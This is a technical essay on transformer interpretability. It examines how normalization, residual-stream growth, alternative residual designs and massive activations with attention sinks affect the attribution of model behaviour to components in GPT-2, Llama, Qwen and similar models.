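Heimersheim takes the small loss penalty as evidence that freezing normalization "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". This overstates the case for frozen attribution, because fine-tuning shows only that a nearby model can perform almost as well without the division. The original model still uses it, as the confidence neurons and the 49 percent error show. The original model's performance collapses when every token gets the same average divisor, but this is not evidence against frozen attribution, which keeps each token's own recorded divisor and so reproduces the run exactly.

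The model without LayerNorm also differs internally, which makes it a risky stand-in for the original. In the ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first token grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600, far beyond other positions. Without LayerNorm, the length stays between about 300 and 500, and Baroni and colleagues saw the same change when they left out the loss term that penalizes uneven sizes. Attention sinks changed less. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 percent, so most sinks do not need an unusually long first-token vector.

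Experiments that remove normalization cover GPT-2 and some smaller models, and Kanavalau and colleagues' 2026 follow-up stays within that range. *MXNorm* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it replaces RMSNorm with a cruder estimate of activation size instead of removing it. Performance held up, and training was more stable when the normalization put a tighter bound on extreme values. This suggests that larger models don't need an exact divisor, but it doesn't show whether they need one at all.

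GPT-2 is also an old design. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, though that alone should matter little. The placement of the normalization could matter more. Patrawala and colleagues report that Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each block, while OLMo 2 normalizes the output instead of the input. When a block's output has its own divisor, removing one head rescales what the other heads in that block write. An analyst who credits single heads must then freeze a second divisor, which adds a second source of error.

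Researchers could answer part of the question without new training by comparing frozen credits with exact direct effects for every head in current models, after subtracting the average logit, and counting how often the frozen credits have the wrong sign. To find out whether normalization is dispensable, they would have to remove it from an RMSNorm model with several billion parameters, using a fixed target for the stream's size, and compare the result with a control given the same fine-tuning. If calibration did not worsen and unfamiliar tokens caused no runaway losses, the divisor would be mainly an aid to training. If calibration still got worse, the larger model would be using the divisor to set its confidence token by token, which frozen credits would not capture.

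## Do early contributions stay readable as the stream grows?

In most models, the residual stream's norm grows with depth as blocks add to it, so the normalization divisor grows too. A write from an early layer keeps its size, so it makes up a shrinking share of what later blocks read, even if no block acts on it. A later block can also delete the write by adding its negative. Dilution and deletion have different consequences for an analyst, and much of the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

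### Growth in GPT-2 XL

In 2023 Heimersheim and Turner plotted the length of the residual vector at every layer in a range of models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, nearly a fivefold increase. Most of the other models also had long stretches of exponential growth, but in some EleutherAI models the vector shrank over some layers. The first token's vector follows a different curve, growing very fast at the start, so they left it out of the averages. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues confirmed on 10 million tokens that the average length rises across layers in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024).

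Accumulation alone would produce much slower growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that the sum of L independent writes, each of length 1, has a length of about √L. After 100 writes, the stream would have a length of about 10, and the next write would lengthen it by only about half a percent. Growth would be only linear even if every write pointed the same way, so exponential growth requires later blocks to write larger vectors.

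Heimersheim and Turner found signs of this in the weights of GPT-2 XL. The matrices W_OV, which map what an attention head reads to what it writes, grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. No single MLP weight matrix grows that fast, but when they fed the MLP blocks random vectors of a fixed size, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 grew at the expected rate. Random vectors activate about four times as many neurons as real ones, so this result is weaker evidence about normal operation.

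Their favoured explanation is that overshadowing old content is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a write, a block has to add its exact negative, but the block reads only a normalized copy of the stream. Suppose an early write put 4 into some coordinate and normalization divides by 10. The block reads 0.4, and weights that multiply this by −10 remove the write completely. On another prompt the divisor is 12.5, so the same block reads 0.32, writes −3.2 and leaves 0.8 behind. Overshadowing doesn't require an exact match, because if every block writes slightly larger vectors than the one before, older writes shrink relative to newer ones.

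Heimersheim and Turner offer this as a guess that they did not test. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should discourage such growth. But weight decay often isn't applied to the learned gain γ in the normalization, so γ can enlarge a block's output without being penalized. *Learning in Compact Spaces* also suggests that γ may be responsible, but gives a slightly different reason for the growth: to overwrite what is there, a late block has to write a vector about as long as the whole accumulated stream. In the EleutherAI models whose streams shrink, the normalization's divisor may be predictable enough for cancellation to work.

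### What a smaller share means

On the website turntrout, Turner illustrates how early writes shrink relative to the stream, using a stream of length 100 that grows by 5 percent per layer. After 30 layers its length is 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about 432. A write of length 5 from the first layer has fallen from 5 percent of the stream's length to about 1.2 percent.

That share is a poor measure of whether a later block can still read the write. A neuron reads along one direction, so its ability to pick up the write depends on how much else the stream holds in that direction. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions. If the rest of its content pointed in random directions, the typical component along any one direction would be the content's length divided by 40, the square root of 1,600. At the start, this background would be 2.5, so the write of length 5 would stand out. Thirty layers later, the background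 would be about 10.8, twice the size of the write.

If later blocks avoid writing in the direction of an early write, a neuron with a large enough weight could still read that write clearly, however large the normalization divisor becomes. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, many pairs of heads use subspaces that overlap less than chance would produce, which suggests that models keep some directions fairly clear. Growth therefore makes early writes harder to read on average, but we can't conclude from growth alone that any particular write is unreadable.

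### How far back layers read

Turner defines the effective layer horizon as the smallest number k for which the model works about as well when each layer reads only what the last k layers wrote. Joseph Miller tested this on GPT-2 XL by removing older writes from the input to every block. The loss was nearly 9 at the shortest horizons and fell towards the normal 3.14 as the horizon lengthened, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 Small seemed too small to show an effective horizon.

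Turner points out a confounder in treating this result as evidence that writes older than about 25 layers hardly matter. With a horizon of 25, the first 25 layers still read everything, including the embedding, so the test restricts only the upper half of the model. The curve would flatten somewhat however far back the layers read. Cutting out old writes also usually shortens the residual vector, so the normalization divisor falls and the remaining writes reach the block amplified. Part of the damage at short horizons may come from these unfamiliar inputs rather than from missing information.

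In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran a more specific test on Llama 3.1 70B, a plain pre-norm model with 80 layers. They subtracted one layer's write from the input to a later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers in between, and measured how much the later layer's write changed. On ten grade-school maths problems, strong effects across token positions were sparse, and the interacting layers were not always close together. So some layers respond to writes made much earlier, which a single horizon for the whole model would hide. Ten problems is a small sample, and the test doesn't show what the long-range connections do.

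Lawson and colleagues looked for persistence by training one sparse autoencoder on the stream at all layers of a model. They expected that a feature, once active at a token, would stay active in later layers. A typical feature was active at several layers over many tokens, but often at only one layer for any single token. Translating each layer with the tuned lens before training made little difference, so a simple change of format between layers probably doesn't explain the result.

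But their method would make a fading feature look like a deleted one. It rescales every activation to the same overall size and, in the main experiments, keeps only the 32 strongest features. An early write of constant length would drop out of those 32 once enough newer writes were larger, even if all of it were still in the stream.

### Deletion of earlier writes

To detect deletion separately, Janiak and colleagues used the projection ratio in their study of a four-layer model:

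PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

Here b is a component's write and a is the stream at some later point. The ratio is 1 if all of the write remains in the stream and 0 if none of it does. Later writes perpendicular to b leave the ratio unchanged, however long they are, so it can show that a write has been deleted but not that it has become small relative to the rest of the stream.

The six heads described earlier, which cancel the first-layer head's write, removed a median of 91 percent of it. In the middle half of cases, the figure ranged from 70 to 113 percent, where anything above 100 means the heads removed more than was there. Janiak and colleagues do not connect this spread to normalization, but one would expect it if the heads had to cancel a write without access to the divisor. Differences in where the heads attend could also cause it. The median of 91 percent shows that cancelling can leave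 little of a write behind, so Heimersheim and Turner's explanation can't hold for every write.

Deleting a write doesn't necessarily lose the information in it. Janiak and colleagues define erasure as a later component removing a write after other components have read it, so its content may survive in what those components wrote. Erasure is more likely to mislead an analyst who credits the original write with an effect on the output. Besides the "top" and "bottom" prompt, they built three more on which the first-layer head appears to favour the right answer, such as "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist". Feeding the head unrelated text left its apparent contribution unchanged on all of them, but doing the same to four other heads severely altered theirs. They advise analysts to test a component on prompts with different correct answers and to check direct logit attribution against patching.

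Evidence from larger models is less specific. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, which they interpret as erasing. It turns positive again around the middle, where layers start to strengthen what is already in the stream.

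This seems to contradict Gerstner and Schütze, who found reinforcing neurons mainly in early-middle layers and more weakening ones later, but the two studies measured different things. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's input and output weights, while Csordás and colleagues compared a layer's entire write with the entire stream. A layer's write could have a negative cosine with the stream because it shrinks a few dominant directions, even if most of the layer's neurons reinforce what they detect. The layer could also delete one feature and write several new ones, and Csordás and colleagues note that the new ones would not show up in the cosine. Neither study shows how many early writes a large model deletes.

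### Weak deep layers

If the stream grows faster than the writes do, late layers can change it less. In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's write relative to the stream is fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers.

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed layers one at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Most of the deeper layers could each be removed with little drop in score. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes the stream after each addition, the deeper layers mattered most. Sun and colleagues also trained two small models that differed only in where they normalize and found the same contrast, so the placement of the normalization is a likely cause.

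They explain it through the Jacobian of a layer, I + ∂f/∂h. The derivative of the normalization is inversely proportional to the stream's size, so as the stream grows, a block responds less to any given change. The ∂f/∂h term shrinks and the layer approaches the identity, passing its input on nearly unchanged. Their averaged Jacobians for LLaMA2-7B do approach the identity with depth.

The paper's abstract says that variance grows exponentially with depth, but its derivation gives exponential growth only as an upper bound, with linear growth as the lower bound. The derivation assumes that weights and activations are independent and normally distributed, and it multiplies the variance σ² by roughly 1 + 1/σ at each layer. Under this rule, variance grows with about the square of depth. The exponential growth in GPT-2 XL depends on weights getting larger from layer to layer, which the derivation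 does not include.

A near-identity layer carries an early write towards the output almost intact, which helps the logit lens and direct logit attribution. But the large divisor in the layer's normalisation also makes the layer less sensitive to the write, so the write can persist to the end of the model without influencing much of the computation on the way.

Calling these layers "weak" is also misleading. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, later layers wrote nearly the same vectors as before, yet the prediction changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. Predictions for later tokens barely changed. The second-half layers seem to adjust the current prediction independently of one another. This favours an additive account, because crediting each block separately loses less when blocks hardly respond to each other's writes. How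 much a layer appears to contribute also depends on the test. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work that removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU but a clear effect on maths.

These results bear on an older idea that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks. *The Hydra Effect* recounts that work on image classifiers reached this conclusion in 2016, along with the conclusion that effective paths are short and layers often don't depend on one another. Turner notes that a short layer horizon would count against this idea, because information could then reach the output only through a long chain of blocks. In Llama 3.1 70B, the chain is a better description of the first half of the network, while the second half is more like an ensemble. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) leans towards the ensemble view. It finds that loss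 falls in inverse proportion to depth, and attributes this to similar layers averaging out each other's errors.

It is still unclear whether the growth of the stream causes the weakness. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. In the deeper ones the final variance was higher and the layers were less useful, but both could follow from depth itself. Sun and colleagues tried to intervene directly with LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalized input to layer l by √l:

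h(l+1) = h(l) + F(Norm(h(l)) / √l)

This slows the growth, and it lowered the loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the scaling brought no discernible improvement in how its models used their depth, on three measures, and instead concentrated computation in earlier layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. Slower growth can evidently help training at moderate depth without making late layers do more.

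### Designs that change the sum

Model developers have also changed the residual path itself. In the table, w(i) is what block i adds to the residual stream, and w(0) in the last row is the embedding.

| Design | Update | Weight on an earlier write | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pre-norm | h(l+1) = h(l) + F(Norm(h(l))) | One | Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 |
| Output normalization | h(l+1) = h(l) + Norm(F(Norm(h(l)))) | One, after the write's own division | Gemma 2, Pangu Ultra |
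| Hyper-connections | X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l)) | C times all later B matrices | Research models |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | The same, with rows and columns of B summing to one | The same, with the total nearly preserved | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash |
| Attention Residuals | Input to block l = Σ α(i→l) w(i) | A softmax weight that varies by reader and token | Kimi K3, AliceAI-Foundation-80B |

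**Output normalization** keeps the unrolled sum and changes only the size of its terms. If the learned gains were all one, every write would have an RMS of exactly 1, and later blocks could not outweigh earlier ones by writing larger vectors. But each block learns its gains, so writes can still grow with depth. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a version for a large dense model in which the initial gains are smaller for deeper networks. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), A.X K1 used output normalization for stability, but its 688-billion-parameter successor dropped it as redundant.

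**Hyper-connections** change the weights in the sum. Before each block, A combines the parallel copies of the stream, which are the rows of X, into one input. Afterwards C distributes the block's write among the copies, while B mixes what they already held. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, unroll the update into

X(L) = B(L−1) … B(0) X(0) + Σ B(L−1) … B(l+1) C(l) w(l)

where the sum runs over all blocks l. In the plain stream, every product of B matrices is the identity. Here an early write passes through every later B, so small departures compound. If each B enlarged a write by 10 percent, 60 blocks would enlarge it about 300 times. In a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained hyper-connections, the largest gain reached about 3,000, and training became unstable.

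The manifold-constrained version, mHC, prevents this by making B doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are nonnegative and each row and column sums to one. Suppose there are two copies, and B keeps 90 percent of each copy and moves the other 10 percent to the other copy. A write of size 5 enters only the first copy. After ten more blocks, the copies hold about 2.8 and 2.2 of it. The total is still 5, but most of the difference between the copies is gone, so a block that reads only the first copy gets little more than half of the write.

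The matrices satisfy the constraint only approximately, because the procedure that enforces it stops after 20 rounds during training. Over the full depth of the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest gain was about 1.6. That is far below 3,000, but an analyst who sums the copies and treats the total as an ordinary residual stream could still be noticeably wrong about an early write. Xie and colleagues also keep the entries of A between zero and one, a restriction that *DeepSeek-V4* retains, so a block can't subtract one copy from another to isolate what differs between them.

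In a preliminary test by Xie and colleagues, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027. The mixing matrix B alone accounted for 0.022 of this, though it is also the part that complicates the analysis.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an open mHC model with 781 million parameters and four copies of the residual stream to test whether the copies hold the same information. They set two copies to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the output distribution this repaired. On average across layers, restoring any one copy repaired at least 58 percent. Two of the copies could largely replace each other, repairing 75 and 81 percent. In another pair, restoring one copy repaired 82 percent and restoring the other repaired 67. An analyst who checked a single copy for an early write might therefore find most of what the model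 uses, or considerably less. Zeros are unnatural inputs, and the experiment held the mixing matrices at their recorded values, so the percentages may differ from those the model would show if the mixing could adapt.

**Attention Residuals** drop the running total. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that fixed weights of one make the stream grow uncontrollably and dilute each layer's contribution. In their design, the softmax weight that block l gives to the output of block i is

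α(i→l) = softmax over i of q(l) · RMSNorm(w(i))

where q(l) is a learned vector specific to the reading block. Since the weights depend on normalized outputs, a longer write doesn't attract more weight simply by being longer, although it still contributes more once the weights are set. Raschka, in an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*, notes that q starts at zero, which gives every earlier output equal weight. An equal average points in the same direction as the plain sum, and the normalization at the start of the block removes the difference in length. At the start of training, then, each block reads what it would have read from the plain stream, and any preference for particular layers is something the model learns.

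That preference can be strong. If a block has 60 earlier outputs to draw on, and one scores 5 higher than the rest, which all score the same, that output gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 59), or about 72 percent, whether it comes from the previous layer or the first. An early write can therefore stay easy to read at any depth. In the plain stream, a block can amplify one early write relative to the others only by reading along particular directions.

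The full version has to keep every earlier output in memory, so large models use one that needs less memory. Block Attention Residuals add outputs in the ordinary way within a group of layers and apply the softmax only across groups. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each group in that model contains eight writes, four from attention and four from the modules that replace MLP blocks. A later layer can raise the weight of a whole group but not of one write within it, so overshadowing can still happen inside a group. In a 48-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that the block version made layer outputs more uniform in size across depth and improved results on every task they evaluated. Raschka points out that the Kimi Linear checkpoint Moonshot released with the same architecture uses ordinary addition. An analyst therefore has to check which version a model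 uses before choosing a method.

Full Attention Residuals give later blocks better access to old writes but complicate interventions. The best reply to Hewitt was that a plain stream carries an added vector v forward with a weight of one. Full Attention Residuals have no shared vector to which an analyst can add v. Adding v to one block's input affects later blocks only through what that block writes. Adding it to a stored output lets later blocks read it directly, but each gives it a different weight, and v can change those weights because they depend on the altered output. Crediting outputs to components is easier to adapt. If the analyst records the weights and divisor from one run, each contribution to a block's input is still a separate term, and the terms add up exactly to that input.

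### What would settle the question

An analyst could follow a known early write through a large model and measure three things at each later layer. The projection ratio would show whether the write was still in the stream. A probe, checked against a control, would show whether other content had obscured it. Subtracting the write from a single later block's input, as Csordás and colleagues did for whole layers, would show whether that block used it. The analyst would need to run the subtraction with the normalization divisor both frozen and free to change, and repeat it with random vectors of the same length as the write.

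A sudden fall in the projection ratio would indicate deletion. A steady ratio with declining probe accuracy would suggest overshadowing. If both stayed steady but subtracting the write had no effect, an auditor could still read the information, but the model's later layers apparently would not use it directly. None of the existing experiments can show which outcome is typical, but repeating these measurements for many writes in models of different depths would.

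Two changes could also make Miller's horizon test more informative. Replacing old writes with their averages, instead of removing them, would keep the inputs closer to normal. Applying the limit only from layer 20 onwards, for horizons of up to 20 layers, would deal with the confounder that Turner identified, but would leave the first 20 layers untested. Models with Attention Residuals offer a more direct measurement, since their weights α record how much each block draws from each earlier group. If late blocks in Kimi K3 regularly gave large weights to the earliest groups, and removing those groups from their input changed what they wrote, early content would be useful at that depth. The next question would be how much of that content a plain stream of the same size fails to deliver.

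## Are massive activations information or constants?

In many models the first token's vector grows far longer than any other, and a few coordinates account for most of that length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the stream at that layer. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, four of about 40,000 values meet both conditions. The largest is 2,622 and the median is 0.2.

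Massive activations may carry information about the input, which would make them the most prominent signals in the residual stream. But if they are the same on every input, they are closer to fixed parameters that the model stores there, and an analyst who interprets them as information about the input will be mistaken.

Attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens as massive activations, but they are defined by the attention a token receives rather than by activation size. A head usually counts as having a sink if one position receives more than 30 percent of its attention on average. The sink ratio is the share of a model's heads that have a sink.

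### How researchers found them

The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Xiao, Tian and colleagues wanted to save memory on very long texts by storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When they kept the last 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 5,158 on a book. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks still gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, whatever their meaning.

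Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even when no token is relevant. The first tokens tend to receive this attention because every later position can attend to them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then connected sinks to spikes. In LLaMA2-7B, spikes occur in the same two coordinates on every input, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in the output of the second layer, and from the third layer onwards most attention goes to the tokens that have them. Some other models also have spikes at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". The fixed coordinates count against Elhage and colleagues' inference that the stream's axes have no special meaning, though they may result from the optimizer used in training.

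### Zero or average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses the spikes' exact values by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average over 100 other texts left it at 4.88. The model depends on the spikes but not on how they vary between inputs, which is little. The largest has an average of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6. The researchers conclude that spikes work as bias terms, constants that a model adds regardless of its input.

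Many prompts begin with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The first position can attend only to itself, so if its token is always the same, its vector at every layer is too, and replacing a value there with its average changes nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their main tests without a BOS token, so their result was not guaranteed in this way. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeated the test on many more models with the BOS token included. Averaging was again harmless, but the test was informative only for spikes at later tokens.

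Their zeroing results are more informative. Zeroing raised perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Within the Gemma 3 family, it raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in the 4B model, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12B model. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models depend on their spikes.

A spike's location might also carry information. The test can't rule this out, because averaging the values leaves each spike at its original token. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, Owen and colleagues found spikes at tokens such as "polished" and "cold", which are neither first tokens nor delimiters. A spike there could at least mark the token for later blocks.

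Image models offer a cleaner test of whether massive activations are constant. One family has extra learned tokens, called registers, and in its largest model all the massive activations are on a single register. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, and accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent. The test replaced whole vectors rather than a few coordinates. Attention in these models also runs in both directions, so the architecture doesn't force the registers to be constant.

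### From one block to another

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed spikes through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the spike, and the residual stream carries it through most of the network. The values that the blocks in between add to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks remove the spike by adding values of about its size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 writes the spike and block 62 removes it.

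A spike is probably easier to delete than most writes, though Heimersheim and Turner thought such deletion would be hard. The spike's size is nearly the same on every prompt, so a late block can cancel most of it by writing a nearly fixed vector.

The block that writes the spike is an MLP. Llama's MLP blocks are more elaborate than the simple version described earlier, because they multiply two reads of the stream together:

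F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the normalized stream, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. At the spike tokens of Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its inputs little. Without it, every output coordinate would be a quadratic function of x. For the spike coordinates, one direction s dominates that function, which gives

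F(x)_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k d cos²(s, x)

where s has length 1 and λ_k is a large constant for coordinate k. The second step holds because x has length √d after normalization, leaving aside the learned gains. (The paper's last line prints √d cos(s, x), which drops the square.)

Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s, which makes d cos² about 1. For a token whose cosine with s is 0.5, d cos² is 1,024, so the block responds about a thousand times more strongly to that token than to a random vector. All the spike coordinates share nearly the same s, which is why they rise together and in fixed proportions.

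The first token reaches this direction because it attends only to itself. Each early attention block therefore mixes in nothing from other tokens and applies the same linear map to the first token (after normalization) on every prompt. In all seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, more than 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary produce a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks reach this direction in a similar way, since they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

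Normalization then gives later blocks almost the same vector from every spike token, regardless of the token's other coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest spikes average about 2,557 and −1,507, so the RMS of the stream at that token is at least 46. Dividing by the RMS reduces the spikes to about 55 and −32, and an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to about 0.004.

A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key, and a head becomes a sink head if its queries point towards that key. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the small angle between query and key creates the sink, even though the first token's keys have smaller norms than those of other tokens.

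The same arithmetic applies to steering. In LLaMA2-7B, a steering vector of length 50 would be less than 2 percent as long as the stream at a spike token, so adding it at every position would barely change the stream there until a late block removes the spike.

### What triggers the spike

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this mechanism. They compared SiLU's inputs and outputs at the first token in six models. SiLU left its input nearly unchanged only in LLaMA-2-7B, where the cosine similarity between input and output was 0.97. In QwQ-32B the similarity was 0.30.

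They propose that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls the spike, coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four, and no other coordinate of the first token reached 2. When they fed the block random vectors, a spike appeared if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates.

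Both accounts describe a quadratic amplifier along one direction. Mao and colleagues prove that when one input coordinate has a large value x, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In their version, the direction lies along a single axis, and SiLU selects which neurons take part instead of passing everything through.

Their evidence that the coordinate controls the spike is weaker. They overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token with a range of values and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. Its share stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5 and fell to 0.46 at −7.5 and below. But zero is an ordinary value for this coordinate, and setting it to zero left the sink intact, so either other coordinates can still trigger the spike or the sink doesn't need a spike. The examples of the spike itself are at +25 and −25, and they can't distinguish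 these two explanations. Some of the 0.46 share may not come from a sink, because the first token of a ten-token sentence would get an average share of 0.29 even if attention were uniform.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the normalization before the MLP a larger role. In Qwen3-4B, the spike appears at layer 7, where the normalization's learned gains enlarge the first token's vector much more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies it further. Removing that normalization made the spike smaller, and removing the MLP made it fade in deeper layers. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, yet after layer 7 the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction on very different prompts.

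Some models, though, use more than one layer to write their spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two spike-writing blocks in Qwen2.5 7B. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build their spikes in multiple stages.

### Sinks without spikes, and spikes without sinks

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested whether spikes cause sinks. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first MLP block writes to the first token. The spike did not form, and the share of heads with a sink at that token fell from at least 85 percent to zero throughout the model.

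So this trained model makes its sinks out of spikes. To learn whether a model has to, researchers must train new ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalize block outputs as well as inputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
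| The same, but normalize queries and keys instead of the attention input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalization with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Give each head a gate that depends on the stream | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Give each head a fixed gate | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Use heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

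DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so it has no shared divisor. The model that used it had more sinks than the baseline and much smaller spikes. In the last row, by contrast, spikes were ten times larger and there were far fewer sinks. Training without weight decay also produced huge spikes, of about 12,000, and somewhat fewer sinks. A spike is evidently one way to build a sink, and ordinary normalization makes this method available. GPT-2 without LayerNorm kept most of its sinks, which supports the same conclusion.

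Massive activations don't require the quadratic amplifier either. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks with single linear layers, or with more attention, the models still developed activations above 600. The values built up gradually over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

Normalizing block outputs is a less reliable remedy than the table implies. An activation of 520 still counts as massive if the median is about 0.5 or less. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both inputs and outputs, and Owen and colleagues found massive activations in all the versions they tested. In Gemma 3, activations exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold. An earlier investigation traced this to the output normalization itself, whose learned gains can evidently undo the limit set by the division. OLMo 2, which normalizes outputs instead of inputs,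 had no massive activations in Owen and colleagues' tests.

### What a sink does for a head

Suppose a head gives a share a of its attention to the sink. Its output, before the output matrix, is

a · v_sink + (1 − a) · (weighted average of the other values)

If v_sink is close to zero, raising a from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the contribution of all other tokens from 0.8 to 0.1. This can nearly switch the head off. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token, whose value vector is the shortest in the paper's example.

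If v_sink is not close to zero, the head adds a constant instead. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens' contribution in LLaMA2-7B is nearly identical at every position and similar across inputs, so they interpret it as a bias. In both cases the sink token supplies no information about the text. The share a varies with the text, but it depends on the query, which the head computes from the stream at the attending position.

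This explains the rows on gates. A gate is a number that multiplies a head's output, and a gate computed from the current stream can do the same job as a sink. Adding such a gate to each head removed most sinks without raising perplexity. A fixed gate barely changed the sink ratio because its value doesn't vary with the text.

An explicit bias works less well as a substitute. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, and the massive activations disappeared. When Owen and colleagues tried this in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Attention moved to the extra key for a few layers and then returned to the BOS token. Rescaling the weights during training worked better, cutting the largest activation to 235 and raising average accuracy on other tasks from 50.3 to 52.5 percent. Attention stayed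 concentrated on a few tokens with every remedy they tried.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues think sinks exist to limit mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and too much averaging makes the tokens' vectors alike. They derive a bound on how strongly one token's starting vector can affect another token's final vector. The bound sums the weights of all paths between the two tokens, where a path's weight is the product of the attention weights along it. If two heads each give 90 percent of their attention to a sink, a path through them that avoids the sink has a weight of at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

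They therefore expect more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80 percent of their attention rises from 46 percent at 8 billion parameters to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became more common with longer texts.

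Their direct test is harder to interpret. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model when they left out the BOS token. But leaving out this token can damage a model. It raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in one of their small models that had always been trained with the token. Similar damage could explain the wider spread in Gemma.

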